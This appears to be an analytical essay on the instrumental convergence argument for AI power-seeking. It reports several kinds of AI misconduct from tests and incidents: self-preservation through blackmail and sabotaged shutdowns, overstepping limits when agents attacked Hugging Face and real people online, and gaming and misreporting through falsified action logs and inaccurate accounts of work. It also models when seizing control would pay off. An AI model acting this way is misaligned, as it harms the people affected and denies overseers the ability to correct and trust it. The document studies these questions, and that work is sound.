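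The obvious reply is that a sophisticated system would treat 97 ways of counting sheep as one outcome. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but thinks it undermines the original argument, which also depended on counting states. A defender can still say that the futures open to an active system differ in ways that matter for many goals, while the states of a sleeping machine hardly differ. That seems right, but it relies on a judgement about which goals are likely, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to avoid such judgements.

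Thorstad also denies that we can learn much about an actual agent by rearranging its goals. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would turn him into a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Thorstad expects training, even if imperfect, to shape a capable AI system's values in a similar way. How reliably training does this is an empirical question, so we can't answer it with a theorem about rearrangements.

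### What random goals would favour

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers that an agent would probably pursue what would help it. Gallow thinks this inference fails because something can be useful without being worth pursuing. He says that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take.

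Thorstad divides the thesis into three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that some means help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would pursue those means. The strongest is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The argument needs the strongest claim, but its supporters often defend only the weakest. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* holds that the argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and questions whether existing accounts can support the conclusion that such systems would be dangerous.

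Gallow tests the middle claim with a superintelligent agent he calls Sia, whose desires nobody knows. He assigns a random value to each way the world could turn out and asks what a rational Sia would choose. In a single choice between two actions, each is equally likely to be the better one, so random desires give Sia no general tendency to prefer seizing a data centre to leaving it alone.

This seems to contradict the three-in-four result because the two cases differ. In the earlier example, a system that stays on can choose again afterwards and pick the best of three states. When Gallow considers series of choices, he too finds a tendency to favour actions that allow more choices later, along with two other tendencies.

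An agent with randomly chosen desires is somewhat more likely to prefer actions with more certain results. An action that could lead to many different worlds has a value close to the average, so it is less likely to be the best option or the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, the action that leaves the least to chance has about a 38% chance of being the best, compared with about 33% and 29% for the other two.

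Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will choose between prizes a and b tomorrow, and today it can rewrite its desires so that it will certainly choose a. If it keeps its present desires, it will get whichever prize it now prefers. It could therefore keep its desires and get a, keep them and get b, or rewrite them and get a. If each result is equally likely to be the best, keeping its desires is better two times out of three. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues against treating this as a general rule, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't clear that the agent fails to take the means to its goals by giving it up.

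None of these tendencies amounts to a desire for power. Gallow shows this with a game of Russian roulette. At each turn Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it chooses again. Because playing on can lead to more choices, random desires favour pulling the trigger. So a preference for more choices can conflict with survival. Gallow also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone picking a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

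His results depend on how he randomly samples Sia's desires. He lets Sia care about everything in a world, including which action it took, so it is as likely to dislike seizing a data centre for its own sake as to like it. This is a fair way to represent complete ignorance of what Sia wants. But people usually give agents goals that concern results. A system that cares only about a company's profits is indifferent to how it earns them, so its reasons to acquire useful means do not compete with random likes and dislikes about those means.

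### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney tries to state precisely what is right about instrumental convergence, using agents that value only final outcomes. In his simplest definition, position X gives an agent more power than position Y if from X it can bring about every mixture of outcomes it could from Y, and more. An agent with a randomly generated goal is then more likely to choose X than Y. If X expands its possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to prefer X and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

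Survival nearly fits this definition, because a destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, while a surviving one could do nothing and get the same result. Information that requires no sacrifice to obtain fits too, because an agent can ignore it. Gallow had warned that such claims become trivial if gaining power requires no sacrifice, because birthday candles would also be useful to everyone on those terms. Tarsney replies that his result shows more than the harmlessness of such power, because it implies a willingness to take risks for power. He admits that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities, so his definition can compare few of these choices.

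When a choice involves such a trade-off, it may be impossible to tell which option gives more power without knowing the agent's goal. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a 25% chance, leaving the other nine at 8.3% each. Tarsney compares an "easy to please" agent with a "hard to please" one. The table gives the expected value of each option, counting a good outcome as 1 and a bad one as 0.

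| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are good | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. He makes an exception for absolute or nearly absolute power, which is the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent would want such power unless its prospects were already very good or seeking power had large downsides. If no one can hope to gain anything like this power in the world where future AI systems operate, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict little about them. He also says he has not shown that real AI systems will have random goals.

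The premise about resources therefore holds in a limited form. More power helps with most goals that concern results, and nearly absolute power helps with almost all of them. Whether a particular system would seek power depends on its goal, its chances of success and its alternatives.

### Could it see the opportunity and use it?

A system that is better than people at nearly everything would almost certainly recognize that computing power and money are useful. Today's chatbots can already explain instrumental convergence because their training data includes writing about it. Acting on the idea is much harder. The system would need access to the outside world and the skill to earn money, copy itself, operate machines or persuade people to help. People may also have ways to stop it, which it would have to overcome. Some critics also argue that physical limits would hold back even a brilliant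 planner, since building something like a chip factory takes more than planning.

These doubts concern the system's chance of success, which would depend on its ability and on how well people had secured their computers and infrastructure. A system might notice an opportunity to take control, estimate its chance of success at one in a thousand, and not try. Whether a system would try therefore depends on both its ability and the value of the goal.

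### When seizing control would pay

Let b be the value to the system of staying within the limits people have set, B the value of successfully seizing control, and q the chance that a seizure would succeed. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, seizing control has an expected value of q × B, and it pays when

q × B > b

A bounded goal is one that a system can fully or almost fully achieve with limited means. Gallow's example is fetching a quart of milk as soon as possible, where hoarding resources would only cause delay. The argument does better if timing doesn't matter and the goal is only for the milk to arrive. Suppose ordinary means give the system a 98% chance of success, and controlling every road and shop would raise this to 99.9%. More resources always help with an open-ended goal, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Suppose a system with that goal could achieve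 only 1% as much within its limits as it could with everything people own.

| Goal | Value within limits (b) | Value after a successful seizure (B) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded: fetch milk | 0.98 | 0.999 | Above about 98% |
| Open-ended: calculate digits of pi | 0.01 | 1 | Above 1% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the type of goal matters so much. With a 10% chance of success, seizing control would be worth about 0.1 to either system. That is far less than the 0.98 the system fetching milk already has, but ten times what the system calculating pi would get by obeying.

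The system's ability to seize control also matters. If its chance of success rises to 99%, seizure is worth about 0.989 to the system fetching milk, slightly more than 0.98. A bounded goal therefore protects well against a system that might fail, but much less against one that almost certainly wouldn't. A deadline helps because, if taking over the roads would make the milk late, B falls below b and no chance of success is high enough to make seizure worthwhile.

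A goal can have a definite end and still be hard to achieve. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a single document, but a system might have only a 1% chance of finding one with the computers it has. If using all the world's computers would make success nearly certain, the system would have the same reason to seek control of them as the system calculating pi. A developer can't make a goal safe just by giving it a definite end, because the system also needs a good chance of reaching that end by ordinary means.

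Developers could instead tell a system to accept any plan that is good enough, such as one with at least a 95% chance of delivering the milk. The system would then have no need to seize control to gain the last few percent. But a takeover that was nearly certain to succeed would also meet the 95% threshold, so the system would still choose it if it found that plan first.

The required chance of success also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If people notice the attempt and switch the system off, failure may be worth nothing, as assumed above. If nobody notices and the system goes back to fetching milk, it has lost very little. If a failed attempt has value f, the required chance of success is (b − f) / (B − f). For the system fetching milk, raising f from 0 to 0.97 lowers the required chance from about 98% to about 34%. Monitoring can therefore deter a system as well as catch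 it, as long as the system expects to be caught.

This calculation doesn't apply to a tool without goals. A protein-structure predictor may be superhuman at its task, but it doesn't value any state of the world, so it has no b or B to compare. Making it more accurate wouldn't change that. The person using it has goals and could use it to seize power, but that would be misuse. If somebody puts a capable tool in a loop that pursues a goal, the combined system is an agent and the calculation applies to it.

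### Constraints that come from training

Developers can also try to train a system to avoid seizing control, whatever its goal. This aversion can be represented as a penalty, c, so that seizure is worthwhile only if q × B − c > b. With a penalty of 0.05, the system fetching milk would never seize control, since even certain success would leave it with 0.949. The system calculating pi would still seize control if its chance of success were above 6%, instead of 1%. Ruling out seizure at any chance of success would take a penalty of at least 0.99. A mild aversion that deters a system with a modest goal may therefore fail to deter one with an open-ended goal.

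Thorstad calls this danger "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some achievable goal so highly that it outweighs the harm of disempowering people. His other example of severe misalignment is an agent that gives too little weight to that harm. He sees no good reason to expect either. A system could also be misaligned without threatening anyone, for example by putting slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

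Small failures of training are easy to find. Researchers rewarded one program for seeing as few dry tomato plants as possible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Others rewarded a program for raising the bottom face of a red block, hoping it would stack the block on a blue one, but it turned the red block over instead. A program trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys as an end in itself, and in places full of keys it gathered them and ignored the chests.

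Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand much more about what people mean. He tested this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagined a superintelligent system that gave everyone tumours because this was the fastest way to find a cure for cancer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused and gave moral reasons.

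The answer is good evidence that the model could recognise a terrible plan. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do during months of work, because a model can describe the right action without taking it. Tests of behaviour are more informative. Thorstad grants that misaligned goals may be hard to detect and that a system with such goals could have a reason to hide them.

Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Thorstad concludes that supporters of the argument haven't shown that many intelligent agents would probably pursue catastrophic power. Tarsney observes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about, though he also thinks it is unclear whether alignment will be difficult. A government deciding whether to allow such a system would need evidence that the chance of it seeking power was very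 low, and Thorstad's objections don't provide that evidence.

### Trade instead of seizure

A system could also get what it needs by selling its work and buying chips and electricity. Trade raises b, the value of staying within limits. Suppose a system values resources in proportion to how much it gets, and people offer it a fifth of everything it wants. Then b is 0.2, and seizure is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 20%. If fighting would destroy half of what the system hoped to gain, B falls to 0.5 and the required chance doubles to 40%.

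Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with countries. A state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, partly because it may care at least a little about the people in them. Rival states also trade when they would lose more from conquest than they would gain. The comparison is limited because no state today is so much stronger than all the others that it could expect to conquer them with few losses.

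The economic principle of comparative advantage suggests that a superhuman system might benefit from trading with people who were worse than it at everything, but it doesn't show that trading would be better for the system than taking their resources. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still gains by leaving the typing to him, because it frees her time for legal work. This example compares trading with working alone, and leaves out the option of taking the assistant's computer and giving it to a faster machine.

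Dependence gives the system a stronger reason to cooperate. As long as people run the power stations and chip factories, a system that disempowered them might lose its own supply of power and chips. Inoue predicts in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* that AI systems in a network of mutual dependence would try to keep it stable, because its collapse would threaten their goals too. This is plausible while the dependence lasts, but better robots would reduce that dependence. A system with a 10% chance of seizing everything would find a deal for a fifth of the resources attractive, but the same deal would no longer be enough to stop it if its chance later rose to 90%.

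One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the order, at no one's expense. Once they want different toppings and stop deferring, one of them can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it. A system with a bounded goal might seldom conflict with people in this way, but one with an open-ended goal would have a use for the land, energy and materials that people need.

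## What tests and incidents show about AI systems seeking resources

No superhuman system exists, so nobody can observe whether one would buy chips or seize them. Researchers can look for similar behaviour in existing AI agents. In 2026, the behaviour of some of those agents also provided evidence that nobody had planned to collect.

A case supports the instrumental convergence argument if a system, without being told to, acquires resources or avoids being stopped because this serves its goal. The program that learned to collect keys for their own sake does not qualify, nor does an agent that copies itself on request. The behaviour should also appear across different goals, as the argument predicts. To be evidence of a bid for broad control, a case would also have to show the system taking more than its task needed, keeping it after the task was over, or trying to stop people from taking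 it back.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes a 2025 experiment on 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an agent that read a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex's instructions were to serve American interests. The emails then revealed that the company was adopting a global strategy, that an executive called Kyle was having an affair, and that Kyle planned to replace Alex that day with a model that shared the new strategy.

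Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, and GPT-4o in 15%. Llama 4 Maverick never did, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

The experimenters also varied the two pressures on Alex separately. Either the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals was enough to make some models misbehave, and no model did so when both were absent. In the runs with only a threat, the emails described the replacement as a better model with the same priorities, so staying in place served no goal that Anthropic had given Alex. Misbehavior in those runs may reflect a wish to continue for its own sake, or imitation of how threatened characters behave in the models' training text, and neither is quite what instrumental convergence predicts.

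Anthropic wrote the emails so that blackmail looked like the only option. For example, colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and nobody who could overrule him was reachable. Models generally chose ethical means when any were available. The blackmail rates therefore describe models with no apparent alternative and can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary office agent would blackmail someone. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

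### The shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, used a much simpler set-up. A model worked through a series of easy problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would run a script that shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs in the first round. Palisade then explicitly told the models to allow the shutdown. Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

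The full study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* by Schlatter and colleagues, covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the models that sometimes resisted shutdown. How often they resisted varied with the wording and position of the instruction. Models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. This is some evidence against the view that the models had a settled preference for staying on, because the position of a sentence shouldn't affect such a preference much.

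### Misread instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a more ordinary explanation for the resistance to shutdown. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's set-up and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main job. The resistance disappeared when they stated in the prompt that complying with a shutdown took priority.

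According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade tried a clearer prompt that put shutdown above all other instructions. Resistance fell in most models, but Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%, so ambiguity is unlikely to be the whole explanation for its resistance.

The two teams disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Palisade's researchers never claimed that the models had a general drive to survive, and they also think the resistance comes largely from trying to complete the task. Instrumental convergence does not require such a drive either, as the example of the robot fetching coffee showed.

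A comment under *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* distinguishes a narrow form of self-preservation from a general one. In the narrow form, a model resists shutdown so that it can finish its task. In the general form, training leaves a model inclined to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The shutdown tests are evidence only for the narrow form. Another comment suggests that models recognise that staying on would help with many goals but give this too little weight to override a clear instruction. If so, resistance depends on how strongly training has taught a model to obey, and that can change between versions.

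The forum post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* also applies the ambiguity explanation to Anthropic's experiment. The explanation fits the runs in which Alex's goal clashed with the company's plans, but it fits less well where replacement was the only pressure. Anthropic also found that models often disobeyed direct orders not to behave this way.

### Protecting another model

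In related tests, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz later examined whether newer models would protect another model from being shut down, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of good interactions with the other model.

A Google DeepMind team had found that sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. The team added that companies' real prompts almost never stress it. Dawn Song, one of the California researchers, told Fortune that her team's prompts had not done so either, so heavy emphasis on the goal can't explain the 99.7%.

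However, rescuing another model does not help the rescuer with its own task. The behaviour may copy the loyalty between colleagues that is common in human writing. The behaviour shows that a recent model will interfere with a shutdown without being asked, but it is weak evidence that models do so because it helps them reach their goals.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, began with a test in which OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days, and about 700 joined the attack.

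Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), attributes about 95% of the agents to an unreleased, highly persistent research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

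An estimated 30% to 40% of the practice programs could not be broken into in the intended way, which led many agents to look for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the secret codes, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any code obtained improperly. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the codes they already had.

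The investigators had an AI system classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
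| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the practice program restarted | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these classifications in detail. Still, the 66 agents interested in infrastructure and credentials come closest to what instrumental convergence predicts. Both are useful for almost any task, and agents working on different programs went after them without a person telling them to. Their final goals were very similar, though, since all were trying to pass the same test. An agent that had directed much of the earlier work also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once others found no link between the company's servers and the test.

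The records also show some agents acting in ways that a drive to survive would not predict. They agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt or end their run, because the results would help the others. Several had already concluded that they would fail, so they had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to cooperate in certain cases, which might explain their helpfulness, but the investigators did not look into this possibility.

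Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. Among the exceptions, one agent held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. No agent in the records reported the attack to a person. Many worked on falsifying the record of their actions, mostly to fool an imagined scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

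Much of this account depends on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used to search more records than they could read. They warn that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. Their remit also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One of the three investigators, giving a personal opinion in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. The incident shows how large an operation agents can organise without instructions from a person, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would do something worse.

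### The British cyber tests

Later in July, agents in tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also targeted real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. A fresh copy of Mythos 5 might therefore misbehave in less than 21% of runs.

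In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but said it was sometimes narrowly avoided. The agent sought accounts, allies and access to other people's computers, which AISI says it did to complete the challenge. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls this kind of unsanctioned action "genie behavior".

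AISI had made such behaviour easier by allowing internet access, switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and never telling the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt is only part of the explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. No agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

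Both July incidents came from hacking tests, where attacking a stranger's computer is close to the assigned task, so they provide limited evidence about AI systems pursuing other goals. The Medicare break-in broadens the evidence slightly because it began with research on medicine spending.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to do complex work with less human help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe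 and described its actions inaccurately. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, though Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report did not identify them.

Jain also said that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard, and described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. The persistence an agent needs for a long project can also lead it to continue when it should stop and ask. This supports the commercial part of the argument, that companies will train systems to pursue outcomes. But OpenAI's stated reasons did not include the model gathering resources or resisting being switched off.

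The evidence on earlier versions doesn't form a clear trend either. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* rates this predecessor as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But Mint reported that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack in AISI's simulations.

### How much control the agents sought

In the shutdown tests and the two July incidents, the systems sought means to complete their immediate tasks. Nobody had asked them to, and in many cases their reasoning included an acknowledgment that they were out of bounds. This is good evidence for the premise that a system can work out which means would help it and act on that. It also shows that the restraints from these models' training were unreliable.

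A lasting aim is harder to find. At Hugging Face, agents passed notes to others as their runs were ending and built tools for the whole group, so the project continued after individual agents had stopped. Its purpose throughout was to pass the test. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, some of the remaining agents told the others or waited.

On July 13, agents obtained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system, and Wijk and colleagues are not sure whether the agents ever used it. This might point to broader resource-seeking, since an agent that values options would be expected to take access before finding a use for it. But the agents used this system to communicate, and many of their plans for cheating involved it. A bid for broad control would also have required trying to stop OpenAI from ending the test, and none of the investigation's main findings concerns such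 an attempt.

### From these agents to superhuman systems

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates three claims that people often confuse: some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations today; without substantial intervention, some future systems will probably do so too; and without such intervention, some will resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The tests support the first claim and make the second plausible, although the paper notes that most of Palisade's results for twelve of its thirteen models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance. The third claim needs much more evidence, because a model that skips a shutdown script to finish some easy problems has risked almost nothing, and even a mild aversion to harming people might stop it if lives were at stake.

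Some of the misbehaviour also came from mistakes. The Hugging Face agents were trying to get past a check that did not exist, and some of AISI's agents wrongly concluded that they had no permitted solution. A more capable system should make fewer such mistakes, so it might have less reason to break the rules, but it would also be more likely to succeed if it did break them. We can't tell from the tests which effect would be larger.

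The absence of any takeover attempt is just as hard to interpret. The earlier calculation showed that even a system with an open-ended goal has no reason to attempt a takeover when its chance of success is small enough. A weak system that would gain from control therefore behaves like one that would not, and their behavior would differ only if they were strong enough to succeed.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested. The newsletter Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raised the concern that it might be pretending to behave well. An agent may also mistake a real maintainer for a character in an exercise and do things to him that it would not do if it knew he was real.

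## Human control when the system outperforms its overseers

Tests on today's agents can't show how a superhuman system would behave, so anyone who built one would need to be able to control it while it ran. People control a system by saying what they want, checking what it did, and correcting or stopping it if something is wrong. All three get harder as the system becomes more capable, though for different reasons.

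| Act | Tool | Human-level system | Superhuman system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what is wanted | The user sets a bounded task, and a vague request usually costs only a second try | People state a goal in ordinary language and answer questions about it, as they would with an employee | People can name an outcome, but the system may find ways to reach it that nobody thought to rule out |
| Check what was done | The user looks at the result or runs a test | An expert can follow any one piece of work, but not all of it | People can check results that come with a proof or a clear measurement, and have to trust the rest |
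| Correct or stop it | The user throws the result away or closes the program | Operators can cut off its access and retrain it, if they notice in time and can reach every copy | Stopping works only if the system accepts it or cannot prevent it |

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) uses "control" more narrowly, to mean preventing failures, and "oversight" to mean people detecting and repairing them. On this view, oversight can prevent a failure only with the help of control. OpenAI's logs of the Medicare break-in let the company check what its agent had done, but only after the agent had finished.

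### Managing ten thousand employees

A human-level system is in many ways like a capable employee. A manager can't read an employee's mind or follow everything he does, but she can give him a goal, look at his results and dismiss him. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre grants that even autonomous systems at expert level might be manageable, since the world is already full of very smart people with plans of their own who are more or less manageable, but he doesn't expect developers to stop at that level.

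The comparison with an employee no longer holds once there are many fast copies. By Aguirre's earlier estimate, the machines that train a model could run up to about 10,000 copies of it. If each copy worked at ten times human speed, together they would do as much work per hour as 100,000 people. They would also work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, making them equivalent to 420,000 full-time employees. A firm with one manager for every ten employees would need 42,000 managers to oversee them.

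In the 16 hours between a manager going home at five and coming back at nine the next morning, each copy does 160 hours of work, or four normal working weeks. If she notices a problem and takes one minute to decide whether to stop them, the copies together do another 1,667 hours of work in that minute.

Checking a sample of the work reveals common faults but can miss rare ones. The copies produce 2.4 million hours of work a day. Suppose the firm employs 100 reviewers who each work eight hours a day and can check an hour of work in six minutes. Together they can check 8,000 hours a day, or about one hour in 300. If 1% of the work is faulty, their daily sample will contain about 80 faulty hours, and they will soon notice the problem. If one copy does one terrible thing a day, they will come across an instance only about once every 300 days on average.

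Copies of a model also tend to share their faults. A bank that catches one cashier stealing has little reason to suspect the rest, but a weakness in one copy of a model is probably in all of them. But developers can test a copy in the same situation a thousand times, which no employee would tolerate, and correct every copy with one round of retraining. This would help a firm most if the faults were common enough for its reviewers to find.

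### Code that nobody has time to read

Programmers already have this problem on a small scale. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript program Bun, used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. As Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, explains, Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and he thought a small team would have needed a full year. The work took 11 days, or about 48,700 lines a day. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.)

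A person would have to read about 100 lines a minute without a break to get through 48,700 lines in an eight-hour day. The full task is larger, because the change added more than a million lines. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need 83 working weeks to read a million lines once.

Sumner therefore checked the process more than the code. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before applying them to all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, copies of Claude were undoing each other's work, so he had Claude change their instructions. Two other copies reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the change, without the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. They once caught plausible-looking code that would have released the same memory twice. Bun also had a test suite with a million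 separate checks, written in a third language, so it could test both the old version and the new one.

The translation step took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and Claude then had about 1,600 compiler errors to fix. Willison (2026) looked inside a released copy of Claude Code and found that the new version of Bun seemed to be running on millions of devices by July.

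This is a good result for AI-assisted checking, but the task suited it unusually well. The old program defined what the new one should do, and a million tests could show where the two differed. Someone who asks for a new pension system has no old version to compare it with and no quick way to test whether it works.

Companies without such favourable conditions are also cutting back on human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, the packages of changes that developers submit for approval. The company reached its target after ten months, and by then it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

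The number of packages per reviewer doubled. Within months of the order, AI systems were reviewing more packages than people were, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers elsewhere also reported a heavier review burden in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Most respondents to the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported a larger volume of submissions. One company, StrongDM, has told its agents that people must not review the code.

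Even so, He and colleagues found that the company didn't have to undo or fix changes any more often than before. Perhaps the human reviewers had not been catching many faults, or the AI reviewers caught them instead. But these measures count only the faults that somebody notices, which excludes a security hole that nobody has used yet. The EU's human-oversight duty would not solve the problem of volume either, because training and authority don't give a reviewer more time.

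### The slow chief executive

Reviewers at that company could still understand any change they had time to read. Aguirre's essay *Control Inversion* (November 2025) considers systems that far exceed people in both speed and understanding. Aguirre argues that such a system would absorb power from its makers instead of granting it. The Future of Life Institute newsletter that announced the essay, *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), presents it as a correction to the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain unprecedented power.

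The abstract of *Control Inversion* sets five requirements for meaningful human control. People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre gives three reasons to think people could not do this with a superintelligence. If the system resisted, they would be competing with something faster and better at strategy. Even if it were perfectly aligned, the gap in speed and depth of thought would make their control impossible or meaningless. Companies and countries in a race would also not take the care that control requires.

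The second reason is the most surprising because it applies even to loyal systems. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of her company. If she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, or ten working weeks. If she takes half an hour to think about a contract, her staff wait 25 hours for an answer.

The chief executive's staff mean well, so they look for ways to avoid delays. They might guess what she would say about small matters, then about larger ones, and send her a summary of the rest. In *Import AI 435*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) describes how such a company would come to "route around" its chief executive and move as much of her authority as possible to itself. He finds the analogy quite persuasive.

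The argument is persuasive about who would make the decisions, but it is less clear that the executive has lost control in every sense that matters. Someone who puts her savings in a fund chooses none of the shares, but she can still take her money out, and she may end up richer than if she had chosen them herself. Similarly, a loyal staff would stop if the executive told them to. But she can no longer tell whether they are still loyal, since she knows the company only through their summaries. If their aims had been slightly wrong from the start, she would have no good way to find out. People would then have to rely on alignment instead of checking, and they would need to get it right beforehand.

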